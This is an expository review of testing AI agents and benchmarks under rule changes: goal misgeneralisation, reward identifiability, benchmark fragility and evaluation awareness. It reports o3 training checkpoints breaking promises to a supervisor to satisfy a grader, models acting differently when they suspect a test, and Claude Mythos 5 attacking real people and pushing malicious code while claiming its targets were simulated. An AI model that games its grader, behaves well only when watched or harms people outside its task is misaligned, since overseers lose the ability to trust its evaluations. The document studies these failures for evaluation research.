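Langosco and colleagues tested the agent with a wall it could pass through. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it kept going right through it. This fits the objective "go right" but not "reach the wall".

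The training method also produces a critic, which estimates how much reward to expect from each situation and guides the policy's learning. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was just to the left of the wall, and seeing the coin made no discernible difference to them. The policy instead favoured moving right, although the two had trained together on the same reward.

A table like this covers only the aims the tester has thought of. For example, an agent that tries to get away from its starting point would also run through the open wall. A mirrored level, in which the agent starts at the right, would distinguish that aim from the aim of moving right. But the agent has had little reason to learn to run left, so a failure there might only show a lack of skill.

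### Why one environment cannot settle the aim

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to work out an agent's reward function from its behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) gives an example of an agent that always takes the shortest path to square x in a grid. The agent could behave this way because only x is rewarding, or because x is rewarding and a second square, y, on one of the shortest paths, carries a smaller reward.

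Moving the walls can separate the two explanations and even measure the reward at y. In their example, the agent turns out to prefer y when y is 4 steps away and x is 11. Suppose the discount factor is 0.8, the agent stays wherever it arrives and collects the reward there at every step, and nothing on the way matters. Then

0.8⁴ × R(y) ≥ 0.8¹¹ × R(x),

so the reward at y is at least 0.8⁷, or 21%, of the reward at x. If the agent goes to x when x is only 10 steps away, the reward at y is at most 0.8⁶, or 26%, of the reward at x. Two layouts have narrowed it to between 21% and 26%.

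Some ambiguity about the reward always remains, because multiplying it by a positive number never changes the best behaviour, and neither does adding a constant if runs never end. A reward of zero everywhere also fits any behaviour, because it makes all actions equally good. Amin and Singh call this representational unidentifiability. They distinguish it from experimental unidentifiability, which arises because the tester hasn't yet tried an environment where two rewards would lead to different behaviour.

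The same ambiguity affects training. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) shows that if a training environment fits two different goals, training may produce an agent that pursues the unintended one elsewhere.

### Choosing environments that identify a reward

Amin and Singh proved that a tester who can set the transition rules freely needs surprisingly few environments. They assume that the reward depends only on the state. Their procedure has three steps:

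1. Pair up the states and let the agent either stay in one or switch to the other. Its choice shows which state has the higher reward. A single environment can compare all the pairs at once, so a knockout tournament quickly finds the best state.
2. Find the worst state in the same way.
3. In every other state, offer the agent a choice between staying there and taking a gamble between the best and worst states. Adjust the odds until the agent is almost indifferent. Those odds give the state's reward on a scale from worst to best.

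Each environment halves the remaining uncertainty, so the number of environments needed for d states and an error of at most ε grows only as log(d/ε). For 100 states and an error of 0.01, about 20 environments are needed.

Because few testers can rebuild an environment so freely, Amin and Singh also tried a version in which the tester can only move walls. They used ten-by-ten grids with one square worth 10 points, five worth 1 and the rest worth nothing. With a single maze, even the best method's largest error on any square averaged more than 5 points. Adding mazes one at a time, each chosen to rule out as many of the remaining candidate reward functions as possible, worked well.

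Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, showed that two environments can be enough if the agent's choices reveal more. They assume an agent that usually picks better actions but sometimes picks worse ones, with probabilities that depend on how much worse they are. Suppose the tester knows these probabilities, π(a|s), exactly. For any function v that gives each state a number, the reward

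R(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(S′)]

produces exactly the observed behaviour. Here λ sets how random the agent's choices are, and E[v(S′)] is the average of v over the possible next states. The terms with v have the same form as potential shaping, with Φ = −v.

In a grid with 25 squares and 4 actions, the reward consists of 100 numbers. The policy supplies only 75 independent ones, because the four probabilities in each square must add up to 1. The other 25 are the unknown values of v.

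Now suppose the tester observes the same agent, with the same reward, in a second environment with different transition rules or a different discount factor. The agent's behavior there gives a second formula for the reward, with its own 25 unknown values. Setting the two formulas equal removes the reward and leaves 100 equations for 50 unknowns. If the two environments differ in the right way, the equations determine the reward up to an added constant.

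Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined "in the right way" as a condition that a tester can check. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the matrix of these equations has rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. In the example, 49 of the equations must be independent. They tested a grid of 100 squares in which an action sent the agent to a random neighbouring square with probability 0.4 in one environment and 0.2 in the other. The condition held, and they recovered the reward.

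They also proved that some rewards are impossible to identify from any number of environments. Suppose a wind blows the agent around and the agent can't affect the wind. A bonus for every step on which the wind blows north would never change the agent's behaviour, so observing it can't reveal the bonus.

A tester may not need the exact reward to predict what the agent will do. Rolland and colleagues give a condition under which every reward that fits the agent's behaviour in the old environments leads to the right behaviour in a new one. In their windy grid, observing the agent under four different wind patterns was enough to predict its behaviour under others, although those observations did not identify the reward.

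The choice of environments matters as well as their number. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) describes two grids with the same kinds of square in different layouts. A reward learned in the first works in both, but one learned in the second may fail in the first. Cao and colleagues also warn that, with some pairs of environments, a slight error in estimating the policy can cause a large error in the learned reward.

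### Telling a wrong aim from a lost skill

All these theorems assume that the agent does well, by its own reward, in each new environment. A person who knows the rules might nearly do so after the walls move, but a trained policy is fixed and may get stuck. If it stops in a corner because it never learned to turn around there, anyone who infers its reward by assuming that it does well will conclude that the corner is rewarding.

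*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the assumption that the demonstrator is optimal. Its method can learn from imperfect agents if someone states how far each one falls short of the best behaviour. This figure is hard to supply for a trained policy in a new environment, because it depends on the reward the tester is trying to find.

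A practical alternative is to measure skill separately. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) scores each agent in three ways:

- **On levels where the intended and suspected goals agree.** A low score means that the agent has lost its skill or never had it.
- **On levels where they differ, by the intended goal.** A low score shows a failure but not its cause.
- **On the same levels, by the suspected goal.** A high score means that the agent is still competent but is pursuing something else.

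In CoinRun, an agent gets no reward whether it falls into a pit or runs past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues therefore counted agents that died or got stuck separately from agents that missed the coin and reached the end.

They also propose a statistical test for when the tester has no particular goal in mind. It compares two explanations of an agent's path. One is that the agent is heading for some goal, and the other is that it follows a fixed table of reactions to what is in front of it. The test averages the first explanation over all possible goals and the second over all such tables. If the goal explanation makes the path more probable and the reward is still low, the agent is probably pursuing the wrong goal.

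In a small grid, this test gave a probability of 99.99% that an agent walking to the goal's old position was pursuing a goal. For an agent that wandered at random until it reached a memorised route, the probability was 7%. But Langosco and colleagues constructed these paths to be clear examples, and they acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

### A network need not have one aim

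All of this assumes that the agent has a single aim. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, give reason to doubt that. They studied one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents, which had been trained with the cheese in a five-by-five region at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the same agent went to the cheese in some mazes and to the top-right corner in others.

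In about 5,000 mazes where the agent had to choose between the cheese and the corner, three distances predicted whether it would reach the cheese: the distance from the cheese to the corner, and the distance from the decision point to the cheese, measured both in a straight line and in steps. The predictions were right 82.4% of the time, while always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after allowing for the number of steps, which suggests that the cheese attracts the agent more when it looks close. A tester who tried only a few mazes might have confidently reported that the agent was aiming for the cheese, or that it was aiming for the corner.

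This makes it risky to say what an agent is "really" aiming at, but rule changes can still help predict what it will do. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find objects in mazes, such as a red cross or a black ring. Some agents trained on one object, and others trained on one and then a second. Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. They tested all 276 pairs of 24 objects, which included colours and shapes that no agent had seen in training.

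They gave each object a score for each agent and modelled the probability of choosing one object over another as depending only on the difference between their scores. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs predicted which object the agent would choose more often in the remaining pairs with 89.73% accuracy. Training had not required the agents' choices to be this consistent. The scores don't necessarily identify a single aim, because an agent can value several colours and shapes to different degrees.

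Agents trained on one object and then another still favoured features of the first object, and reversing the order could change their preferences considerably. Testing an agent only on its latest task could therefore miss an aim left over from an earlier task.

One agent's preference for shape or colour may not carry over to other agents. Brown and Young found that shape usually mattered more than colour. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line and then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour rather than shape.

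### Tests on language-model agents

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a grid and asked it to reach a goal square. Its performance did not change significantly when they rotated, reflected or transposed the grid, or swapped the start and the goal. An agent that had learned to go right, like the one in CoinRun, would have failed many of these tests.

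They then added an object that looked like a goal. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When they removed the door, the key became useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. Of its moves that did not follow a shortest path, 75% went towards the key.

A model that goes for a key it doesn't need may be attracted to the key itself, or may wrongly believe that it will need it. More generally, a poor move can come from a wrong belief, a preference for the wrong outcome, or a failure to act on its beliefs or preferences. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) separates such causes by using the activity inside a model's network to estimate what the model believes about its surroundings. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly distinguishes having an ability from using it for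 a given goal, and found that most models did not fully use their abilities.

A more worrying pair of aims is doing what the developer intends and doing what the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, both aims lead to the same actions, just as aiming for the coin and aiming for the end of the level did in CoinRun. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two aims by changing what a model believes about the scoring rules.

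Researchers trained two copies of the same model on invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and a company leadership that demands honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. Both copies were then given a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that they needed to complete the task. A model that follows the leadership should break the promise more often when the leadership wants the task finished, while a model that follows the grader should break it more often when the grader rewards finishing.

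The models were intermediate versions from the training of OpenAI's o3, without safety training:

| Version | Broke the promise: grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Both versions favored the grader, the late one much more strongly. A second test, in which the model had to decide whether to falsify a report, had similar results.

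Højmark and colleagues had to reverse both preferences because, in early trials where they changed the beliefs about only one party, the models often inferred that the others wanted the same thing. They also chose not to state the preferences in the prompt, because a model may recognise a test. In one transcript, a model decided to side with the users because it expected graders to reward that, so its action would have suggested a different aim from its reasoning.

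The late version might also have learned the documents better. Højmark and colleagues examined this and several other explanations and found that none adequately explained the change. In separate tests of coding style, the effect of conflicts involving the grader grew during training, while the effect of conflicts between other parties changed comparatively little. Better memory of the documents should have strengthened both effects.

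Højmark and colleagues also checked the method on three copies of a model, which they had trained to please the grader, the users and the leadership respectively. The method mostly identified the right party. But on three of four coding tests, the copy trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. They attribute this to the original model's lean towards the grader and to weak training of that copy. A small lean towards the grader is therefore hard to interpret, but the late version's gap of 78 percentage points is much harder to dismiss.

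## Does a benchmark score survive changes that should not matter?

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, and people usually read the score as a measure of some ability, such as school mathematics. A tester can treat the whole evaluation as the system under test. The inputs include the questions, the software that runs the model and the look of the scenario, and the output is the score. If the score changes when the tester alters something unrelated to the claimed ability, the score depends on a hidden assumption.

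Scores also move by chance. If a model answers each of N questions correctly with probability p, its score will typically miss p by about

√(p(1 − p)/N).

With p = 0.88 and N = 100, the standard error is 3.2 percentage points, so about 95% of scores will fall within 6 or 7 points of 88%. A tester has to allow for this variation before counting a lower score as a violation.

### School mathematics with new names and numbers

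GSM8K is a popular collection of school word problems. It is public, so models may have seen its questions in training. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of the questions into templates in which a program could replace the names and numbers. They generated 50 new versions of each question and tested 25 models.

Most of the models did worse on the new versions, although GPT-4o's score barely changed. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Scores also varied between sets of 100 questions built from the same templates, by around 15 points for the small model Phi-3.5-mini. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning.

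*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025) reanalysed the results and found much weaker evidence. The variation between sets is about what chance would produce. Phi-3.5-mini averaged 82.1% on the new versions, and at that accuracy, the best and worst scores on 50 independent sets of 100 questions should differ by about 17 points. Three models had significantly lower average scores on the new questions than on the originals, one scored significantly higher and 21 showed no significant difference. Taken together, the models tended to do worse on the new questions, but the evidence for this was also weak.

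The new questions may also have been harder. In one template, the original question involves 62 toys, but the program chose totals between 100 and 500. The reanalysis measured how often two models made mistakes when adding numbers of different sizes. From these error rates, it estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all the sums in that template right 82.1% of the time with the new numbers and 86.6% of the time with numbers closer to the original. This difference of 4.5 points is most of the 5.9 points the model lost on the whole benchmark, but one template can't show how much larger numbers mattered in the other 99. For Llama-3-8B, the estimated difference was only 0.8 points.

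Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, ran 20 of the models again. Their statistical model gave each template its own difficulty, so that an easy template did not distort the comparison. The scores of eight models changed significantly, whereas chance alone would produce about one such result in 20 tests at the usual 5% threshold. They also confirmed that the numbers in the new questions were larger overall, and after they adjusted for this, four of the eight changes were no longer significant.

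They then reworded the worked examples that came before each question, another change that shouldn't matter. For five of the eight models, the gap between old and new questions was no longer significant under any of the four rewordings. The other results suggest that different models have different weaknesses. Phi-2, for example, showed no significant gap when it wrote a short program to do the arithmetic, so it probably struggled with the arithmetic rather than with working out what to calculate. There were only two models for which Długosz and colleagues found no explanation other than patterns learned in training. All 20 models are small and old, so these results are weak evidence of what current models can do.

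### When an irrelevant sentence is not irrelevant

Mirzadeh and colleagues also added to each question a sentence that seemed relevant but should not have affected the answer. This lowered scores by up to 65%, and the 2025 reanalysis found that all 25 models did significantly worse. The added sentences might explain these drops, which are too large to be due to chance.

Suppose Mia buys 6 boxes of 10 pencils, and the question is how many pencils she has bought. Adding "Four of the pencils are shorter than the others" should not change the answer. Adding "She later returned two of the boxes" is less clear, because a reasonable person might wonder whether the question is about the pencils she kept. A model that subtracts 20 has interpreted the question differently, so it may be wrong to count its answer as a failure.

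A repeat of the experiment in March 2026 suggests that such sentences matter a great deal. It tested GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 with newly written sentences, because the original ones were not public. Before the added sentences were screened, scores again fell sharply. But another model judged only 117 of the 945 sentences to be truly irrelevant, and on those questions the three models lost at most 2 points, which could be chance. Screening may have kept the easiest sentences as well as the fairest ones, and 117 questions are too few to rule out a small effect, but they show no sign of the original collapse.

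### A faulty benchmark or a fragile model?

When a score falls after a change, the tester has to find out whether the change broke the benchmark or exposed a weakness in the model. To help tell which, the tester can test many models, give the changed tasks to people, and run a reference solution, which is an answer or program known to be correct.

| What happens after the change | Most likely explanation |
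|---|---|
| The reference solution fails | The change broke the task or its answer key |
| The reference solution passes, but people and most models do worse | The task became harder |
| People do as well as before, but most models do worse | The models share a weakness, perhaps because they trained on the same public questions |
| People and most models do as well as before, but a few models do worse | Those models are fragile |

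No single check can show both that the new questions have correct answers and that they are as easy as the old ones. Mirzadeh and colleagues reviewed ten versions of each template by hand, and looked again at any question that fewer than two models got right. These checks can catch a wrong answer key, but they don't show that the difficulty stayed the same. A reference solution has the same limitation, since a program adds 412 and 87 as reliably as it adds 31 and 8. Comparing difficulty requires solvers that sometimes make mistakes, such as people, or a separate test of the suspected source of difficulty, like the addition test in the 2025 reanalysis.

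Comparing many models can also mislead, because they may all have memorised the original questions. As with the Atari games, testing people can help show whether the change made the task harder, but here they should not have seen either version before.

Reference solutions are more useful for coding benchmarks, in which a model typically has to fix a bug in a program. A tester can rename the functions, files and variables throughout the program, its tests and the known fix. If the tests still fail before the fix and pass after it, the task is intact, and a model that solved the original but fails the renamed version may have depended on familiar names. The tester should also check that the new names are as informative as the old ones, because "calculate_tax" helps any programmer more than "f17" does.

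Changing the request is riskier. If a tester shortens a detailed bug report to a one-line complaint, the known repair still passes, but the solver may no longer have enough information to find it, which could explain a drop in its score. Benchmarks for agents that book flights or meetings have the same problem, including the one described earlier, where a paraphrase could omit "cheapest".

### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

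A benchmark score also depends on the harness, the software that connects the model to the tasks. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games without instructions. ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a harness adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*).

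The games are the same in both setups, but the model's memory works differently. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which covers an earlier version of the model, explains that the standard setup carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The adapted setup also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that earlier work stays available.

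The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions taken by those who completed it. The 70.3% therefore measures how efficiently GPT-6.2 Astra learns and plays when it has to write down everything it will need later, and the 100% measures the same thing when it has the memory system its developer built for it.

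ARC Prize ran the earlier GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The reasoning setting changed the score by up to 45 points in the standard setup and by about 3 in the adapted setup. Oddly, in the standard setup the model did twice as well with no private reasoning as with a little. This may be because a model without private reasoning thinks in its visible notes, which the standard setup keeps, while a model with low effort does some of its thinking in private and then loses it. If so, the score partly measures where the model writes its thoughts.

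### The case for each setup

ARC Prize argues that the standard setup gives every model the same minimal interface, so scores from different companies are comparable. It also provides all the information a player needs, and ARC Prize thinks a future general intelligence should be able to succeed under these conditions. The standard setup also leaves more room to measure progress. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62.7% and 70.3% in it, compared with 99.9% and 100% in the adapted setup, where there is almost no room left to improve.

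OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues for the adapted setup, using an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official software deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, and its products normally preserve it. When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

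Testing every model through the same minimal interface isn't necessarily neutral. If one company trains its models to rely on private reasoning and another trains its models to keep good notes, deleting the reasoning hurts the first company's models more. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports a related dispute over whether the official tests of OpenAI's model used an older type of interface that lacked some features. Letting the model keep its reasoning also makes the comparison with people fairer, since a human player can remember the plan behind the last move.

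Preserving the reasoning is close to a relaxation, so a higher score is not a violation, but it does show that the lower score depended on how the software handled memory. This matters if the claim is that a model can learn unfamiliar games, because an arbitrary loss of memory is a distraction from that ability, but the loss is part of the test if the claim is that the model can manage its own notes.

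Mixing the two setups gives misleading comparisons. Comparing GPT-5.6 Sol's official score of 7.8% with GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% suggests a gain of 92 points, but the gain was 55 when both models used the standard setup. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised OpenAI for using the 99.9% score to announce an era of artificial general intelligence. Its title goes too far, since both the model and the setup contributed. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% with similar help, though on the public games.

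The choice of games also affects the score. GPT-5.6 Sol's official score was 7.8%, but with the same software it scored 13.3% on the public games. Strands Agents, which makes software for running agents, reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with its product, compared with a listed score of 30.16%. That comparison isolates the effect of the software only if both scores come from the same games.

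ARC Prize now publishes both results and labels the setup for each, so readers can see the assumption behind each score and whether one model beats another in both setups or only one.

### Does an agent behave better when it thinks it is being tested?

Some evaluations measure conduct instead of skill, such as whether an agent will cheat, deceive its user or damage a system. Their results are useful only if the agent behaves the same way outside the test. The corresponding invariance relation is that an agent should behave the same way whether or not a scenario looks like a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) calls this property evaluation invariance. Anthropic also asks for it in its published principles for its Claude models, but allows a model to point out that it may be in a test.

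To check the relation, a tester can build pairs of scenarios. Suppose an agent keeps a company's accounts, makes a mistake and could hide it by deleting a log. The tester writes two versions with the same instructions, tools, mistake and opportunity to delete the log:

- In the **artificial version**, the company is called Test Corp, its folders contain only the files needed for the task, and one of them is labelled "scenario 14".
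- In the **realistic version**, the company has an ordinary name, and the folders contain old invoices, half-finished drafts and unrelated messages.

The tester runs each version many times and compares how often the agent deletes the log. The clues must not change which action is right. If the tester tells the agent in the artificial version that all the files are dummies, deleting one does no harm, and a difference in behaviour may be a false alarm. The extra files in the realistic version could also distract the agent, so the tester should check that the agent notices the log equally often in both versions.

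A clear difference between the versions is good evidence that the signs of a test affect behaviour. Equal behaviour is weaker evidence, because the agent may suspect a test in both. Let s be the share of runs in which it suspects a test, b₁ the rate of bad conduct when it does, and b₂ the rate when it does not. The overall rate of bad conduct is

s × b₁ + (1 − s) × b₂.

If the versions differ only in how much suspicion they arouse, the realistic version will produce more bad conduct than the artificial one by

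(s_artificial − s_realistic) × (b₂ − b₁).

An agent might never delete the log when it suspects a test, and delete it half the time when it does not. If it always suspects a test in the artificial version and never in the realistic one, its deletion rates in the two versions differ by 50 percentage points. If it also suspects a test in 96% of realistic runs, the difference is only 2 points, and the tester would need several hundred runs of each version to detect it reliably.

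The 96% comes from a report by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The model may not have believed this every time it considered it, so the real loss of information may be smaller than in the example. But the tester can't assume that a scenario seems real to a model just because it seems real to a person.

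A model may recognise a test without saying so, as cheema notes, so Anthropic looks for suspicion in the activity inside the model as well as in what it writes. In 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, this internal evidence suggested that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected one of its choices. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. cheema mainly criticises Anthropic for saying little about how, or how much, this awareness changed the model's behaviour. It is a problem if a model behaves better because it suspects a test, but it may not be if the model only adds a comment about the test.

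Comparing the runs in which the model suspects a test with those in which it doesn't can be misleading, because the two groups may differ in other ways. For example, a model may become suspicious mainly when the chance to cheat is unusually obvious. Changing the model's beliefs by training it on invented documents, as in the experiments on o3 described earlier, avoids putting clues in the scenario, but the tester still has to check that the training changed only the intended belief.

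### Bad behaviour in a test is still evidence

A model's suspicion that a situation is simulated weakens the evidence from its good behaviour more than the evidence from its bad behaviour. In July 2026, during an AISI test of hacking skills, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the situation in a simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

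A stated belief that nothing is real may therefore be an excuse for an action rather than its cause. Even a sincere belief can be wrong, as it would have been in the original incident. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad conduct as important evidence of a fault even if the model reasons that the situation is simulated. They found similar behaviour in models from other companies, though it was especially prominent in Mythos 5.

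Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause was better training or greater awareness of being tested. Either could lower the rate of bad conduct. Paired scenarios could separate the two only if, in a substantial share of runs of the realistic version, the newer models don't suspect a test. If they still behave well in those runs, better training is the more likely explanation.

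## What does passing every test show about generality?

Generality is the ability to do well in many different situations, including ones unlike those in training. Passing a long series of rule-change tests does not by itself show generality, because an agent that always does nothing can pass many of them. In the maze, it stays at the start whether the walls are grey or blue, so its result never changes. It also passes the plain relaxation test, because it fails both before and after a gap opens and so does no worse in the easier maze.

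This problem has turned up in τ-bench, where agents handle customers' requests for an airline or a shop and a program checks the final state of the company's database. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the right response leaves the database unchanged. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that an agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o passed 35%. The problem was smaller in the shop tasks. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that an empty run passes 5 of the 115.

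A directional relation can expose the do-nothing agent. If the tester makes the ticket refundable and keeps the request the same, the database should now change. But an agent can respond in the right direction and still fail at its task. For example, an agent that takes one step towards the exit of a maze and then stops will turn the right way when the tester moves the exit, but it won't reach it. The tester therefore also needs to require minimum competence, such as reaching the exit in at least 90% of the unaltered mazes.

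The choice of source cases also affects what a pass shows. Zhu and colleagues mention a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. If the tests use only negative numbers, a program that always returns zero will pass. An easy precaution is to run a do-nothing agent through the whole series, because passing a test that this agent also passes is not, by itself, evidence of ability.

### What sixty passes prove

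Suppose a competent agent violates a relation on a share p of all rule changes, and the tester draws n changes independently. The chance that the agent passes every test is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the violation rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After 60 passes with no violations, the bound is about 5%, so the agent may still fail one rule change in 20. A bound of 1% takes 299 passes, and a bound of 0.1% takes 2,995.

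When a side effect does not appear in a medical trial, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thorough the detection methods were. The same question applies when an agent passes every metamorphic test, because a relation with a very loose threshold may never register a violation.

The formula also assumes that the tests are independent. Sixty changes may really be six ideas with ten versions each, such as ten wall colours and ten positions of the exit. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses a standard correction for this. If the tests come in groups of m and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, then n tests are worth roughly

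n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The correction is only approximate, but it shows how quickly the evidence can shrink:

| How the results of the 60 tests are related | Worth about | Upper bound on the violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 60 tests | 5% |
| Six groups of ten, correlation 0.1 within a group | 32 tests | 9% |
| Six groups of ten, identical results within a group | 6 tests | 39% |
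| All 60 pass or fail together | 1 test | 95% |

*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) shows how much an upper bound on an error rate depends on the unit counted. It checked an automatic evaluator for false alarms on 20 components and found none, which gives an upper bound of 13.9% on the false-alarm rate. Counting each component once per operating regime gives 54 cases and a bound of 5.4%. The paper based its decision on the 20 components.

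Even moderate dependence between tests makes a perfect record more likely. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses a model of software in which failures can come in clusters. A system that fails 5% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 60 independent tests in a row. If each failure has a 50% chance of being followed by another, that chance rises to about 20%.

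A perfect record can also mean that the tests were too easy or the check was broken. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) points out that a few failures can therefore make an assessment more convincing. If the results had been very strongly correlated, the system would have passed everything or failed everything.

### Random, hand-picked and worst-case changes

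The 3/n bound applies only to the distribution from which the tester drew the changes. If all 60 were colour changes, an agent could pass every one and still fail whenever the layout changes. Similarly, KernelBench, which tests programs for graphics processors, ran each program on random numbers but never varied the shape of the data or its layout in memory. Zhu and colleagues found that this overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points.

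The bound doesn't apply when a designer picks the changes by hand, because they aren't sampled from a distribution. Passing 60 hand-picked tests therefore doesn't justify claiming that the violation rate is below 5%. The designer may also share the agent's hidden assumption. Someone who never noticed that all the training mazes had grey walls is unlikely to think of painting them blue. Hand-picked tests are still useful for checking known risks, and an expert may use them to find a fault much sooner than random sampling would.

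To justify such a claim, the tester can list the possible changes and draw from them at random. Blüml and colleagues report that HackAtari has more than 224 variations across more than 33 games. If a tester drew 60 of them at random and the agents trained for those games passed them all, the bound would apply to HackAtari's variations. It would not cover changes that can't be made by editing the game's memory, such as moving the ladders in Kangaroo.

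Random draws are a poor way to find rare failures. If one change in 1,000 breaks the agent, 60 random changes will miss it 94% of the time. Gross and colleagues describe search methods that use the results of earlier runs to choose starting conditions where a policy is more likely to fail. The genetic algorithm that found extra failures in Leela worked similarly. For metamorphic tests, the search should look for the largest violation rather than the lowest score, which may come from a change that makes the task impossible.

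A failure found by search shows that a fault exists, but not how common it is. If the search finds nothing, the tester can't use the number of attempts as n in the 3/n formula, because each attempt depended on the one before. Kaur counts a whole adaptive search as one trial, however many attempts it includes.

The value of that one trial as evidence depends on how well the search separates faulty agents from sound ones. If the search reports a failure for 90% of faulty agents and 10% of sound ones, a clean result is nine times as likely for a sound agent as for a faulty one. If false alarms raise the rate for sound agents to 85%, a clean result is only 1.5 times as likely. A tester can estimate these rates by running the search on agents with known faults, such as a Pong agent that follows the opponent's paddle, and on agents without them.

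### When the tests become training targets

A developer who finds a violation will want to train it away. Helff and colleagues did this by using the renaming check as a reward, and Langosco and colleagues did it by moving the coin in some training levels. But random variation may produce very few levels in which the intended and unintended goals conflict. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* reports less goal misgeneralisation when training levels are instead chosen for high regret, meaning that the agent does much worse on them than the best possible policy would. An agent that runs past a moved coin has high regret on that level, so training concentrates on such levels.

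Developers can train language models on invariance relations in a similar way. In consistency training, a model answers a plain prompt. The developer then adds an irrelevant cue, such as a user's guess at the answer, and trains the model to respond as it did without the cue. Irpan, Turner and Kurzeja (2025) used this method in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* to make Gemini 2.5 Flash less likely to agree with users' mistakes or to be tricked into breaking its safety rules. The model supplies its own target answers, so the method needs no answer key and the targets don't go out of date.

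The benefit can extend beyond the changes used in training. In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024), training against one kind of misleading cue reduced biased reasoning on eight other kinds. This result is the best argument for training on the relations, because it suggests that a model can learn something more general than the tests themselves.

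Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023), in *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*, trained language models on some of the kinds of test used in CheckList and held back others. The models improved greatly on the kinds they were trained on, but could get worse on other kinds and on ordinary data. Some passed the tests with degenerate solutions that made them almost useless on the ordinary task.

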